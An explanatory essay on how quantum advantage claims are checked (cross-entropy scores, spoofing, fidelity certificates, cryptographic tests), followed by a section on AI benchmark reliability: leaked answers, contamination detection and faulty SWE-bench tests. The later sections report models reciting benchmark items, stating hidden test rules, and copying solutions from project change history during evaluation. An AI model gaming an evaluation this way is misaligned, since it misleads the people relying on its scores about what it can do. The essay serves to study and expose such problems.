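Suppose a two-qubit circuit should produce 00, 01, 10 and 11 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. A perfect device returns each string with its ideal probability, so the mean ideal probability of the strings it returns is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.365. Its score is 4 × 0.365 − 1 = 0.46.

| Method | Strings returned | Mean ideal probability | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
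| Perfect device | All four, in the right proportions | 0.365 | 0.46 |
| Random guessing | All four, equally often | 0.25 | 0 |
| Naming the likeliest string | 00 every time | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The last method scores more than twice as high as a perfect device, although its output does not resemble the correct distribution. A device that stayed in the state 00 would get the same score with a fidelity of only 0.5.

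In a large random circuit, a few strings are much more likely than average and most are less likely, in a pattern physicists know in advance. A perfect device produces the more likely strings just often enough to score 1. The most likely string of a 53-qubit circuit should have about 37 times the average probability, so a program that found and repeated it would score about 36. Repetition is easy to notice, but a program can also raise its score in subtler ways. Zhao and colleagues matched Sycamore's score partly by dividing strings into groups and keeping the most likely one from each.

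The score is still useful for an honest but noisy device. If such a device samples correctly in a fraction F of its runs and returns random strings in the rest, its score on a large random circuit is about F, which is also roughly its fidelity. Estimating the score also takes relatively few samples. Hangleiter puts the minimum at about 1/F², or 250,000 strings for a fidelity of 0.002. The standard measures of distance between two probability distributions would need exponentially many.

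### When the score stops tracking fidelity

Suppose each qubit has an error with probability ε in each layer of gates. A circuit with n qubits and d layers then runs without error with probability (1 − ε)^(nd), which is close to e^(−εnd). Fidelity falls at this rate however strong the noise is. The score falls at the same rate only if ε is below c/n, where c is a constant that depends on the gates and how the qubits are connected. Since εn is the average number of errors per layer across the chip, c is the boundary that Google put at no less than 0.47 for two-dimensional grids.

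Above the boundary, more noise keeps lowering the fidelity but no longer makes the score fall faster. With one error per layer, the fidelity after 20 layers is about 2 × 10^−9. If the score's decay rate levelled off at 0.47 per layer, the score would be about 8 × 10^−5, or 40,000 times the fidelity.

The score and the fidelity can differ because some errors damage the quantum state without changing the measured strings much. Gao, Kalinowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Linear Cross-Entropy as a Measure for Quantum Advantage*, trace the effect to where the errors occur. For example, a phase flip reverses the sign of half the amplitudes. If it happens just before the measurement, every string keeps its probability, because probabilities depend only on the squared size of the amplitudes. The score doesn't change, but the fidelity of a typical random state drops almost to zero. Two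 consecutive errors can also cancel each other, which happens about one time in ten. These effects are small when errors are rare and independent, and Gao and colleagues expect the score to overestimate fidelity by only a few per cent in the early experiments by Google and USTC. According to Hangleiter, Sycamore was right at the boundary, while Google's later chip was well below it.

A classical program can deliberately exploit the difference between score and fidelity, which is called spoofing. The score roughly adds across separate systems, while fidelity multiplies. If two independent halves each have a fidelity and a score of 0.1, their combined fidelity is 0.01, but their combined score is 1.1² − 1 = 0.21. A spoofing program therefore adds strong noise at chosen places to break the circuit into small pieces, then simulates each piece separately. The resulting full state is badly wrong,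 but the score remains fairly high. The program can raise the score further by choosing strings that its own calculation makes likely, as in the two-qubit example.

Gao and colleagues wrote such a program. It reached only 5% to 12% of the experimental scores in a few seconds on one GPU. But its score declines more slowly with circuit size than a noisy device's does, so they expect it to overtake the devices if engineers add qubits without improving the gates. The score is poor evidence about a list of strings from an unknown source, though it is good evidence about a machine whose noise its operators have measured carefully.

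### Extrapolation, Bell tests and the charge of circularity

Calculating the score requires ideal probabilities that are supposed to be infeasible to compute, so experimenters estimate it for their largest circuits. They extrapolate from a series of smaller circuits, or they run circuits with the same number of gates but a structure that classical computers can simulate. Google also scored its real samples against simplified versions of the circuit. Hangleiter calls the result "a proxy of a proxy" of the fidelity, but considers it sound because the different methods give the same value. That value would be wrong only if something changed exactly at the step to the full circuit, and by the same amount for every method.

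Hangleiter compares this evidence with the early Bell tests. A Bell test measures pairs of entangled particles and compares their correlations with a limit that holds for any theory in which particles carry definite properties and cannot influence each other faster than light. Alain Aspect and others found correlations above the limit in the 1980s. Their experiments left loopholes for contrived explanations, which later experiments closed. Hangleiter doubts that anyone would now say the early tests had failed to show a violation of the limit, and he expects advantage experiments to follow the same course.

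The comparison with a Bell test works well for checking whether the device did what its operators say, but less well for checking whether a classical computer could do the same. A theorem sets the classical limit in a Bell test, whereas the limit in random circuit sampling is only the performance of the best classical program so far. Pan and colleagues would still have been able to simulate Sycamore even if its fidelity had been measured perfectly.

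Critics, some of whom build quantum computers, also object that the checks are circular. In *Observable Estimation in the Absence of Classical Verification*, a paper from IBM and the software company Algorithmiq, Barron, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) say that researchers trust a quantum result when it agrees with a classical one, although the purpose is to go beyond what classical calculation can reliably provide. IBM adds that noise may behave quite differently in the hard circuits than in the easy ones used for extrapolation.

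Hagar (2026), a researcher in the history and philosophy of science at Indiana University, argues more broadly in *The NISQ Trap* that the theory behind large quantum computers assumes a certain kind of noise, and that checking this assumption at scale would require the kind of quantum computer the theory promises. Hagar also sees a "closed loop" in the choice of experiments, because noisy machines can run only shallow or highly structured circuits, which classical methods handle well. By Hagar's count, all but one of the flagship demonstrations lost their claim to quantum advantage within 18 months, because someone reproduced them classically, they turned out to rest on structure that classical methods can use, or a theorem covered them.

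That count is too harsh. It includes Google's 2024 samples from the Willow chip because of an asymptotic theorem about noisy circuits, although nobody has reproduced the samples. Sycamore's claim also stood for two years. The objection about noise is harder to answer, and researchers have responded with checks that either assume less about the noise or test the assumptions on the hard circuit itself.

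### Running the circuit backwards

Every quantum gate has an inverse. If a perfect machine runs a circuit and then the inverse gates in reverse order, every qubit returns to 0. An experimenter can count how often this happens without simulating the circuit. Hangleiter reports that Quantinuum's researchers used this method to estimate the fidelity of their 56-qubit random circuits. In the simplest case, errors are equally likely in the circuit and its inverse, and independent between the two, so the return rate is the square of the circuit's fidelity. A return rate of 1% would then mean a fidelity of about 0.1.

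Martiel and colleagues say that the method needs noise that has no memory, does not depend on the gate and is uniform within each layer. Other noise can make the machine look better than it is. For example, if a gate always rotates a qubit slightly too far and its inverse rotates it too far in the opposite direction, the two errors cancel.

### Google's Quantum Echoes

In Google's Quantum Echoes experiment, announced in October 2025, a quantum computer runs a random circuit, disturbs one qubit, runs the circuit in reverse and measures another qubit. If the disturbance has not spread as far as the measured qubit, that qubit returns to its starting state. The average result, called the out-of-time-order correlator (OTOC), indicates how far the disturbance has spread. Google also measured a more complicated version that runs the circuit forwards and backwards twice.

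The output is a number instead of a set of random strings, so a second quantum computer should get the same number. Google calls this "quantum-verifiable". Hangleiter prefers "hopefully-in-the-future-verifiable", since nobody can do the check until there is a quantum computer that people already trust.

Until then, the evidence is again an extrapolation. Hagar notes that Google claimed an advantage at 65 qubits but compared its results with exact answers only up to 40. Noise shrank the signal so much that Google had to multiply it by about 20, a factor taken from a separate run without the disturbance. The accuracy score was a correlation across 50 circuits after each dataset's mean and variance were removed, so it cannot detect results that are all too high by the same amount or too large by the same factor.

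The claimed 13,000-fold speedup also depends on the classical method used for comparison. According to Hagar, that figure applies to a tensor network that keeps every gate and works within limited memory. Google's supplement also describes a method that removes some of the gates. By the paper's estimate, this method could match the chip's accuracy in minutes to hours per circuit on the Frontier supercomputer, compared with 2.1 hours on the chip. Google ruled it out because nobody can determine its error at 65 qubits without an exact simulation, but nobody can check the chip's error that way either. Google can at least measure the noise in its chip, which gives its projection some support, but the large speedup depends on excluding the method that removes gates.

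Even Hagar accepts that nobody has reproduced the experiment and that no theorem covers it. *An efficient classical algorithm for OTOCs in chaotic quantum dynamics* (Liu, Quek and colleagues, November 2026) came closer, with an algorithm that calculates both kinds of correlator for typical circuits on a line of qubits, in a time that grows only as a power of the circuit size. Chaos, often regarded as an obstacle to classical simulation, helps here by suppressing all but the leading terms of the calculation. The paper leaves open the case of a two-dimensional grid, which is how Google's qubits are arranged.

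### A certificate for IBM's hard circuit

The three papers IBM announced on 30 July 2026 all try to check the process that produces the answer. The paper by Martiel and colleagues provides a certificate, which is a lower limit on the fidelity of a circuit that was too hard to simulate at the time.

1. **Measure an easy circuit.** Without its T gates, the circuit is a Clifford circuit, and its ideal output state passes a large set of joint measurements with certainty. The fidelity is the average result over the whole set, and a random selection is enough to estimate it, however many qubits there are. This step assumes nothing about the noise. The fidelity of the original 70-qubit circuit was 0.32.
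2. **Add T gates where the error checks cannot detect them.** IBM's machine performs a T gate by shifting the reference for its later pulses, so the gate should add no noise. The same errors should then get past the checks as before. The share of runs that passed did stay the same, within statistical error.
3. **Subtract the worst possible loss.** In the easy circuit, an undetected error either leaves the final state unchanged or ruins it completely. T gates cannot make a ruined state any worse, but they can turn a harmless error into a harmful one.

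The third step gives the inequality behind the certificate:

fidelity of the hard circuit ≥ fidelity of the easy circuit − probability of a harmless error in an accepted run.

The bound for the original circuit was 0.284 at 95% confidence. For the 64-qubit ring that replaced it, the easy circuit's fidelity was 0.38, and the possible loss, estimated by simulating errors, was about 0.01. Subtracting the upper limit of the loss from the lower limit of the fidelity gave a bound of 0.349. These figures apply only to accepted runs, about one in 2,600.

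The certificate depends on weaker assumptions than the cross-entropy score does. The noise may be strong, uneven and correlated in space and time, but it must consist of random bit and phase flips, which IBM achieves by randomizing the gates, and it must not depend on the details of the circuit as a whole. Martiel and colleagues also describe how the certificate could fail. For instance, a pure phase error on the T gates would lower the fidelity without triggering any check. They consider this physically unrealistic and tested for such problems on circuits with fewer T gates. They could still measure the fidelity directly with five T gates and calculate the cross-entropy score with 75, and both results agreed with the bound.

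A reader also has to trust IBM's account of its measurements. Hangleiter calls this the "trusted experimenter scenario" and warns that in schemes of this type, anyone can easily make up strings that pass the test. This trust is reasonable for a published experiment with open data, but a customer renting a remote machine may want more assurance.

The exact simulation by Manabe and colleagues then provided an unusually good test of the certificate for the first circuit. They used a logarithmic version of the cross-entropy score to estimate a fidelity of about 0.35, with a 95% interval of 0.298 to 0.403, which lies entirely above IBM's bound. The estimate assumes that the noise scrambles the output evenly, but it comes from a completely different calculation than the bound does. However, a bound on fidelity does not show that a task is hard, and the ring circuit also lost its advantage, despite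 its higher bound.

### Agreement between machines

The other two papers from July have no such certificate for their hardest results. Barron and colleagues used 56 qubits to study a quantity closely related to Google's correlator, which they call the operator Loschmidt echo. They varied one setting of the circuit and compared the quantum results with those of two classical methods. A tensor network agreed with the quantum computer at one end of the range, and a method that tracks a random selection of terms agreed at the other. In between, all three gave different answers, and no exact calculation was available to check them.

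Noise weakened the signal, so the researchers also ran the circuit without the disturbance. The ideal result is then exactly 1, so the measured value shows how much signal the noise has removed. They divided the other results by this value to correct them. The correction is valid if noise weakens the signal equally with and without the disturbance. To test this on the hard circuit, they varied the noise by using two processors, running one of them with slower gates as well, and adding artificial noise in two more settings. The uncorrected signals differed by up to a factor of two, but the corrected ones agreed to within 0.03.

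IBM's announcement describes these as "effectively five quantum computers", which makes the evidence sound more independent than it is. The five settings used only two chips, both made by IBM, and the same correction method. Their agreement makes an error specific to one chip or one noise level unlikely, but an error in the correction method could affect all five in the same way. In shallower circuits with known answers, the corrected values were slightly too high. Barron and colleagues also used a more demanding method that gives error bounds, but their main results with it are for shallow circuits that classical computers can still check. They conclude that the quantum result is more credible than those from the other methods they considered. That conclusion is reasonable but weaker than the "quantum advantage" in IBM's announcement.

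*Resolving Structure in Prethermal Floquet Dynamics with Precision Quantum Computation* (Leviatan, Watad and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of this kind. The Israeli company Qedma led the work, which used up to 74 qubits on IBM's processor to simulate a magnet under repeated pulses. The magnetization oscillated with a period about four times that of the pulses, and the oscillation shrank surprisingly slowly as the system grew. Exact simulation reached only 35 qubits in this study. For 51 qubits, approximate classical methods were reliable up to about the 11th pulse cycle and agreed with the quantum computer until then. After that they became unreliable, even in a calculation that kept about 10^12 terms on 12,888 nodes of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku.

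Leviatan and colleagues corrected for noise in two ways. One method measures the noise and adds random operations that cancel it on average, and the other extrapolates to zero noise, as IBM did in 2023. The two methods agreed over the period that both covered. The team also repeated some of the cycles on two Quantinuum machines, whose qubits are trapped ions instead of superconducting circuits. The correction on those machines did not use a measured noise model, so an error in IBM's noise model could not have carried over. An error shared by such different machines and methods is much less likely than one shared by two IBM chips, but this check covers only the repeated cycles. Agreement of any kind also shows only that the answer is probably right, and doesn't rule out a better classical algorithm.

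### Tests for a machine nobody trusts

A cryptographic proof of quantumness lets an ordinary computer test a quantum computer without trusting its operator. Zvika Brakerski and colleagues proposed the best-known version in 2018. The tester chooses a function for which every output comes from exactly two inputs. Finding both inputs is infeasible without a secret key, which the tester keeps. The quantum computer applies the function to a superposition of all inputs and measures the output, which leaves it with a superposition of the two matching inputs. The tester then asks at random for either one of the inputs or the result of a measurement that depends on both. A quantum computer can answer either request. If a classical program could do the same, someone could run it twice from the point just before the request, make a different request each time, and use the two answers to break the cryptography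 that protects the function.

Passing an encryption-based test is much stronger evidence than a cross-entropy score, because the tester can check every answer with the key and cryptographers have tried for years to break such encryption. But Hangleiter estimates that the test needs roughly as many qubits and gates as factoring large numbers. Hagar points out that no demonstration of quantum advantage has used such a test.

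Theorists are looking for tests that take less computation. One idea is to hide a secret in a circuit that looks random, such as an output string that appears far more often than the rest. The tester knows the string and only has to look for it in the samples. The secret is hard to hide well enough, and people have found ways to extract it from some of the most promising designs. Deshpande and colleagues propose another scheme, Hidden Code Sampling, as a step towards a test that classical computers can check.

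The game that Quantinuum's researchers played, which Starr reported in September 2026, avoids both problems. The referee knows the two groups of strings and can tell immediately whether an answer is right, and the proven classical limit doesn't depend on the security of a code. But the player needs its input as a quantum state, so a customer with only an ordinary internet connection could not use the game to test a remote machine.

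### Results that are hard to find and easy to check

Checking a quantum computer's factorization of a 2,048-bit number would require none of these methods. Finding the factors is beyond any known classical method, but anyone can multiply them and compare the product with the original number, without using a noise model or trusting the operator.

Mathematical proofs can have the same property. If someone writes a proof in the language of a proof checker such as Lean, the program tests whether each step follows from the rules of logic and earlier results. The check is mechanical and usually fast, even if the proof took years to find. Unlike some AI benchmarks, it doesn't depend on an answer key that could be wrong.

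On 6 October 2026, OpenAI provided a large test of this kind of evidence by posting 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that the manuscripts contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, and that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) says the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, 2026) found that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check.

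If a paper has checked code, readers can accept its theorem without trusting OpenAI or knowing anything about the model, once they confirm that the code states the same theorem as the paper. That takes far less work than checking the proof. No later discovery can make the theorem false, whereas a better algorithm can overturn a quantum advantage claim at any time. Mathematicians need to read the other 55% of the papers. A sign error is easy to miss in an ordinary manuscript, but a proof checker would reject any step that depended on it.

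A reader can't infer how often the model succeeds from the theorem being true. The model solved or made partial progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or roughly 9%, so the share it fully solved is lower. The rate also depends on how OpenAI chose the problems. A 9% rate would be more impressive on open questions that experts had worked on for decades than on a set that included many neglected questions. Without the figure of 4,000, a reader could not estimate the rate, because the 722 manuscripts would look the same whether the model had failed on 400 problems or 40,000.

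A proof checker also cannot show whether a result is new. The theorem may already be in an old paper, perhaps one in the model's training data, and checking this requires a literature search. Reproducing a forgotten proof is useful, but it is weaker evidence that the model can solve a problem nobody has solved.

The code also doesn't reliably record who did the work. A person may have suggested the main idea, picked the best of many attempts or repaired a gap before the checker accepted the proof. Most problems got a single prompt, which suggests little human help in the search itself, though people still chose the questions. To judge what the model can do alone, a reader would need the prompts, the number of attempts and a list of any later edits, though none of this affects whether the theorem is true.

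## Leaked answers and faulty tests in AI benchmarks

Few AI benchmarks use a grader as reliable as a proof checker. Scores usually depend on an answer key or on program tests that people wrote. Leaked answers and tests that check too little raise scores, while wrong answer keys and tests that reject good solutions lower them. One benchmark can have all of these faults, so a plausible score may come from two large errors that happen to cancel.

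To check a score, a reader can go through these steps in order:

1. Turn the percentage back into a number of tasks, and note the version of the benchmark and who ran it.
2. Find out who had access to the questions and answers, and since when.
3. Look for traces of the test in the training data or in what the model writes.
4. Compare the score with the model's score on questions it cannot have seen.
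5. Read a sample of tasks together with their answers or tests, including tasks the model passed.
6. Recalculate the score without the doubtful tasks and see whether the claim survives.

The second step often fails because records are missing. Eriksson and colleagues report that researchers often cannot trace who made a benchmark dataset, or when and how they made it.

### Looking for traces of the test

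The oldest check is a text search. A program searches the training data for each run of, for example, 13 consecutive words in a test question. When OpenAI checked its GPT-3 model this way in 2020, the search flagged over 90% of the questions in some benchmarks. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites this figure as evidence of how common contamination is. But the benchmarks with the most flagged questions were reading tests built on passages from the web. When OpenAI's researchers checked some of the matches by hand, they found the passages in the training data, but not the questions and answers. Text search also misses reworded or translated questions, and usually only the developer can run it, because outsiders don't have the training data.

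A canary string is a long random code that a benchmark's makers put in its files. Developers can search their training data for the code and remove any document that contains it. If a model can complete the code, it has almost certainly trained on one of these documents, since the code is too long and random to guess. But a model may have trained on the questions even if it can't complete the code, because people copy the questions into forums and other datasets without it.

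Some checks for leaks use the probabilities a model assigns to words. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they were trained on than to new text, so an unusually high probability for a test question suggests a leak. This is weak evidence, because a question in plain, predictable language also gets a high probability. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) also cites work showing that later training by reinforcement learning can hide contamination.

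In 2023 Yonatan Oren and colleagues proposed a better statistical test, based on the order of the questions. That order is usually arbitrary, so a model that wasn't trained on the file should not systematically assign it a higher probability than other orders. The tester compares the probability the model assigns to the whole file in its published order with the probabilities it assigns to 99 random orders. The published order would rank first by chance only one time in 100. The test's advantage over the other checks is that its false-alarm rate is known. The test misses leaks in which the questions were in a different order or scattered across many documents, and it needs probabilities that many companies don't release.

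Recitation is easier to interpret. Early recitation tests gave a model half of a question and asked for the rest, but the first half often reveals much of the second. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) avoids this problem by giving each model a few solved examples and one test question, then letting it continue writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the answers. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the model's text matched the question, any options and the reference answer.

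HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of it from memory, including the typo "examble". Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced 73.8%, DeepSeek's model 9.1%, and Tencent's 6.7%. All four are base models, which have been through only the first stage of training.

Even this strict rule produces both false positives and false negatives. On WinoGrande, a test of paired sentences that differ by a word or two, all four models had match rates of 13% to 14%, because a model can construct one sentence from its twin. HumanEval+ uses the same problems as HumanEval with more tests and rewritten solutions. The rule counted only 6.1% of its items as leaked for ERNIE, but a model that can recite nearly all of HumanEval surely has an advantage on HumanEval+ too.

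Finished chatbots normally stop after answering, so testers look for other signs that tests have leaked. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks at a computer's command line, grades models with hidden tests. Rylan Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker found that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 stated rules from the hidden tests, as if they were in its instructions, in 23.3% of its attempts. Its predecessor never did. K3.1 kept following such a rule even after the testers changed the task to contradict it, which is hard to explain as a good guess. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a repeat of the experiment, in which K3.1 stated hidden rules on nine of 63 tasks and its predecessor on one. Some of the nine may be false alarms, since an automatic judge counted them. In one example, the model was asked to list its instructions for a Bach-style harmonization and gave the four vocal ranges that the hidden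 tests check, but a model that knows music theory might have come up with those anyway.

### Questions the model cannot have seen

The checks above look for a leak but don't measure how much it raised a model's score. Researchers can measure that by writing a new test that closely resembles the old one. The best-known example is GSM1k, from 2024. Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI hired people to write about 1,200 school arithmetic problems modeled on GSM8K, a popular test from 2021. The new problems matched the old ones in the number of steps and in how often people solved them. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems (13 in the first version of the paper), while the strongest models of the time did about equally well on both.

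A twin test works even if nobody knows how the leak happened, but the new questions must be as hard as the old ones. If they are slightly harder, a clean model's score will also drop. Xiao and Cheng found this problem with reworded questions, which take less work to produce than new ones. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible ending for a short text, clean models lost about 21 points after rewording, as much as models that had trained on the test. Xiao and Cheng therefore subtracted a clean model's drop from that of the model they were checking. Rewording also fails if the developer trained the model on reworded questions. Xiao and Cheng studied eight such models, and the rewording check missed all of them, though a comparison with newly written questions exposed them.

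In programming, testers can change the task instead of the wording. MaxxBench takes 89 tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark, alters the requirements or the starting code, and updates the tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a replication in which DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. Overfitting may explain these drops, but the comparison includes no model known to have been trained without the original tasks, so part of the drop could come from the altered tasks being harder.

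Another option is to use questions written after the model's training ended, such as this year's competition problems. A new question can still resemble an old one, and the training date a developer publishes may not cover later updates. Comparing older models with newer ones doesn't work well either. Xiao and Cheng tried this on 12 models and 11 benchmarks, and for nine of the benchmarks, every model was recent enough that its training data could have included the test. In a larger collection, the few models too old to have been trained on the test were also weak, so the comparison could not show whether newer models scored higher because of leaks or real progress.

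The surest protection against leaks is a private test set that only its makers hold. But every run on a commercial model sends the questions to the developer's computers. Questions can also leak indirectly, for instance if a developer trains a new model on the output of one that has processed them. Outsiders also can't inspect a private test for errors.

### How much a leak adds to a score

Deliberate leaks raise benchmark scores substantially. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compared two versions of a small model, one trained on clean examples and the other on a mixture that included three copies of six benchmarks. The clean version averaged 42.5% and the contaminated one 53.3%. A third version, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, reached 61.2%, a larger gain than the leak produced. Xiao and Cheng estimate the effect of training directly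 on a test set at 18.7 points, with wide variation between models.

Leaks early in training matter less than later ones, but their effect can return. For *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers planted answers from seven benchmarks in the training data. The benefit grew with the number of copies and faded as training continued, though it was still measurable for answers repeated 144 times. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026), a contaminated model lost its lead over an uncontaminated one during further training on general text, then regained it in the later stage that teaches a model to do particular tasks. The gap after that stage was more than 2 points in nearly all cases. A base model that seems to have lost the benefit of a leak can therefore become a finished model with an inflated score.

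Some researchers find that leaked answers have very little effect on the scores of models that companies released. Xiao and Cheng ranked 47 public models on four benchmarks, first with the original questions and then with reworded ones. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The largest effect was 16.4 points, for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K, but 95% were 3.5 points or less. *MathConstruct* (2025), a benchmark based on olympiad problems, produced a similar result. Of 12 models tested on reworded problems, only OpenAI's o1-mini showed a noticeable drop, of 4.0 points with a margin of 3.6, and the drop was no longer significant after a correction for testing 12 models.

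These are good reasons not to dismiss a ranking merely because the test is public. They are weaker reasons to trust absolute scores, because a leak that helps every model equally raises the scores without changing the ranking. Xiao and Cheng's models are also old, from the generation of Llama 2 and Llama 3.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* recalculates four recent base models' averages over 20 benchmarks, counting every recited item as wrong. Leakage varied widely among the models. DeepSeek's and Tencent's lost 1.5 and 1.3 points, Xiaomi's lost 5.0, and Baidu's lost 16.6, which moved it from first place to last.

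That calculation exaggerates the damage, because a model may be able to solve a problem it can also recite. Baidu's model scored 91.2% on GSM8K and recited 80.1% of the questions. Without credit for the recited questions, its score falls to 17.2%. But those 17.2 points come from the 19.9% of questions it did not recite, so it got about 86% of them right, compared with about 92% of the recited ones. If 86% is its real ability, the leak added about 5 points instead of 74. On OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, the corresponding figures are 97% and 99%. However, the model may also have memorized many of the questions it did not recite. Testing it on new questions of the same difficulty would show whether it can solve them without memorization.

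### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, published in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a bug report and the code from before the repair, and writes its own repair without seeing the tests. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, the tests come from the pull request that fixed the bug, meaning the set of changes a programmer submitted to the project. They check that the bug is gone and that nothing else has broken.

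Many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers on each. The 500 tasks they kept became SWE-bench Verified, and AI companies routinely quoted their scores on it when they released a model. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI abandoned the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that decision.

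OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that the task didn't specify. For example, one task is to make a program read Python's type hints when it draws diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't named in the description, so a working fix that uses a different function name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. One description covers a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests also cover two others that the same pull request fixed. The remaining seven tasks had other faults.

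The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model kept failing, so it is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. The engineers did not review the other 362 tasks. They were also unlikely to find many tests that accept incorrect fixes, because a model would regularly pass those tasks and OpenAI would not have selected them.

If a model that hasn't seen leaked answers fails all 82 flawed tasks, it can pass at most 418 of 500, or 83.6%. The reported score of 80.9% is about 404 passes, 14 short of that limit. If all of those passes were on sound tasks, the model solved nearly 97% of the sound tasks. But OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had passed 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve. If 31 of the 404 passes were on such tasks, the model solved only 373 of the 418 sound ones, or 89%. The score alone can't distinguish these two cases, and in both it understates the share of well-posed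 bugs the model can fix, even though leaks may have raised it.

The ceiling is not exact, because a model can pass an over-strict test by guessing the right name or by having seen the original repair. One task in Django, a package for building websites, requires a new parameter called `edit_only` that the description never clearly asks for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning stated that the parameter had appeared in about version 4.1 of Django and predicted that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. Over-strict tests lower the scores of models that haven't seen the repairs but not of those that have, so the two faults together distort a comparison more than either would alone.

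OpenAI then looked for leaks more systematically. It gave GPT-5 the full details of each task and up to 15 turns to get another model to reveal what it remembered. A second AI model judged the replies, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three models it questioned could reproduce some repairs or descriptions:

- GPT-5.2, given part of a bug report about missing usernames, wrote the exact repair. It included a check for a missing password, which the report did not mention.
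- Claude Opus 4.5, from Anthropic, named the file and function for a bug in an astronomy package and quoted the programmer's comment word for word.
- Google's Gemini 3 Flash needed only the task's identification number to give the description and the repair.

These examples show that the models had seen some of the answers. OpenAI does not say how many of the 500 tasks each model could recite, so nobody can adjust the scores for the leak. The models may never have trained on the benchmark itself. The repairs are part of the projects' public history, and the tasks' identification numbers include the original pull request numbers, so training on GitHub, which hosts the projects, could be enough for a model to learn the answers. This makes deliberate cheating a less likely explanation, but the score is still an unreliable measure of how well a model repairs new bugs.

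### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks from the same kind of source. OpenAI's search for leaked answers had found fewer and milder cases in that benchmark, and no model had reproduced a complete fix from memory. OpenAI had not yet audited the benchmark's tests in the same way.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted on the forum LessWrong the next day, reported an audit of 100 random tasks done with help from Claude. The most common fault it found was tests that barely checked the requested feature. One task was to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supplied an email address. In another task, the tests came from a version of the software in which the "is not one of" operator behaved like "is one of", so a correct solution would fail. A commenter who had audited the whole set estimated that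 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

OpenAI's own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026), reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents marked 200 of these as broken, with a researcher making the final decision. Human reviewers, with five engineers assigned to each task, marked 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

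A score of 80.3% cannot come from the sound tasks alone:

- 80.3% of 731 tasks is about 587 passes.
- 731 tasks minus 249 broken ones leaves 482.
- 587 passes minus 482 leaves 105.

At least 105 passes were therefore on tasks the engineers had marked as broken. This minimum assumes the model passed every sound task. If it passed 90% of them, about 153 passes were on broken tasks. The agents marked only 200 tasks as broken, which lowers the minimum to 56.

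Tests that check too little probably account for many of these passes, since a model can pass them with an incomplete repair. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. Even if the model passed all 69, another 36 passes were on tasks with a different main fault, such as an over-strict test or a misleading description. Some models may have remembered the original repair, and some looked it up. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark in mid-June because models had copied solutions from a project's change history, which they can do even if the solutions were not in their training data.

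The reviewers may also have been too harsh. An over-strict test rejects many correct solutions but not all, and a model can sometimes infer an unstated requirement from the surrounding code. The engineers marked 49 more tasks as broken than the agents did, and the two groups often disagreed about the type of fault. OpenAI does not publish which broken tasks the top model passed, so readers can't tell how many of the 105 passes each cause explains.

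Faulty tasks can also push scores in opposite directions. The Decoder describes a task whose instructions call for one space where the hidden test expects two, so a model that follows the instructions fails. If every broken task had this kind of fault, such a model could not score above 66%. Weak tests raise scores instead, and if every broken task had them, a mediocre model could pass all of those tasks and score much too high. A reader who knows only that 30% of the tasks are broken therefore can't tell whether a score is too high or too low.

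OpenAI also stood to gain from the benchmark's retirement. In Artificial Analysis's index, OpenAI's coding agent with GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests. It moved ahead of one of Anthropic's agents after SWE-bench Pro was replaced. But the independent audit from February makes it hard to dismiss OpenAI's findings as self-interested.

Reviewing tasks by hand is expensive, and 82 flawed tasks got into SWE-bench Verified even though three engineers had reviewed each one. Developers of automated methods hope to catch more flaws at lower cost. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, use an AI agent to look for unstated requirements and weak grading. Truong, in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, describes a way to find suspicious questions at scale, including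 ones where the grader marks "4.00" wrong because the answer key has "4". Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, warn that one common type of audit, which changes the questions slightly and compares the results, produces fragile conclusions.
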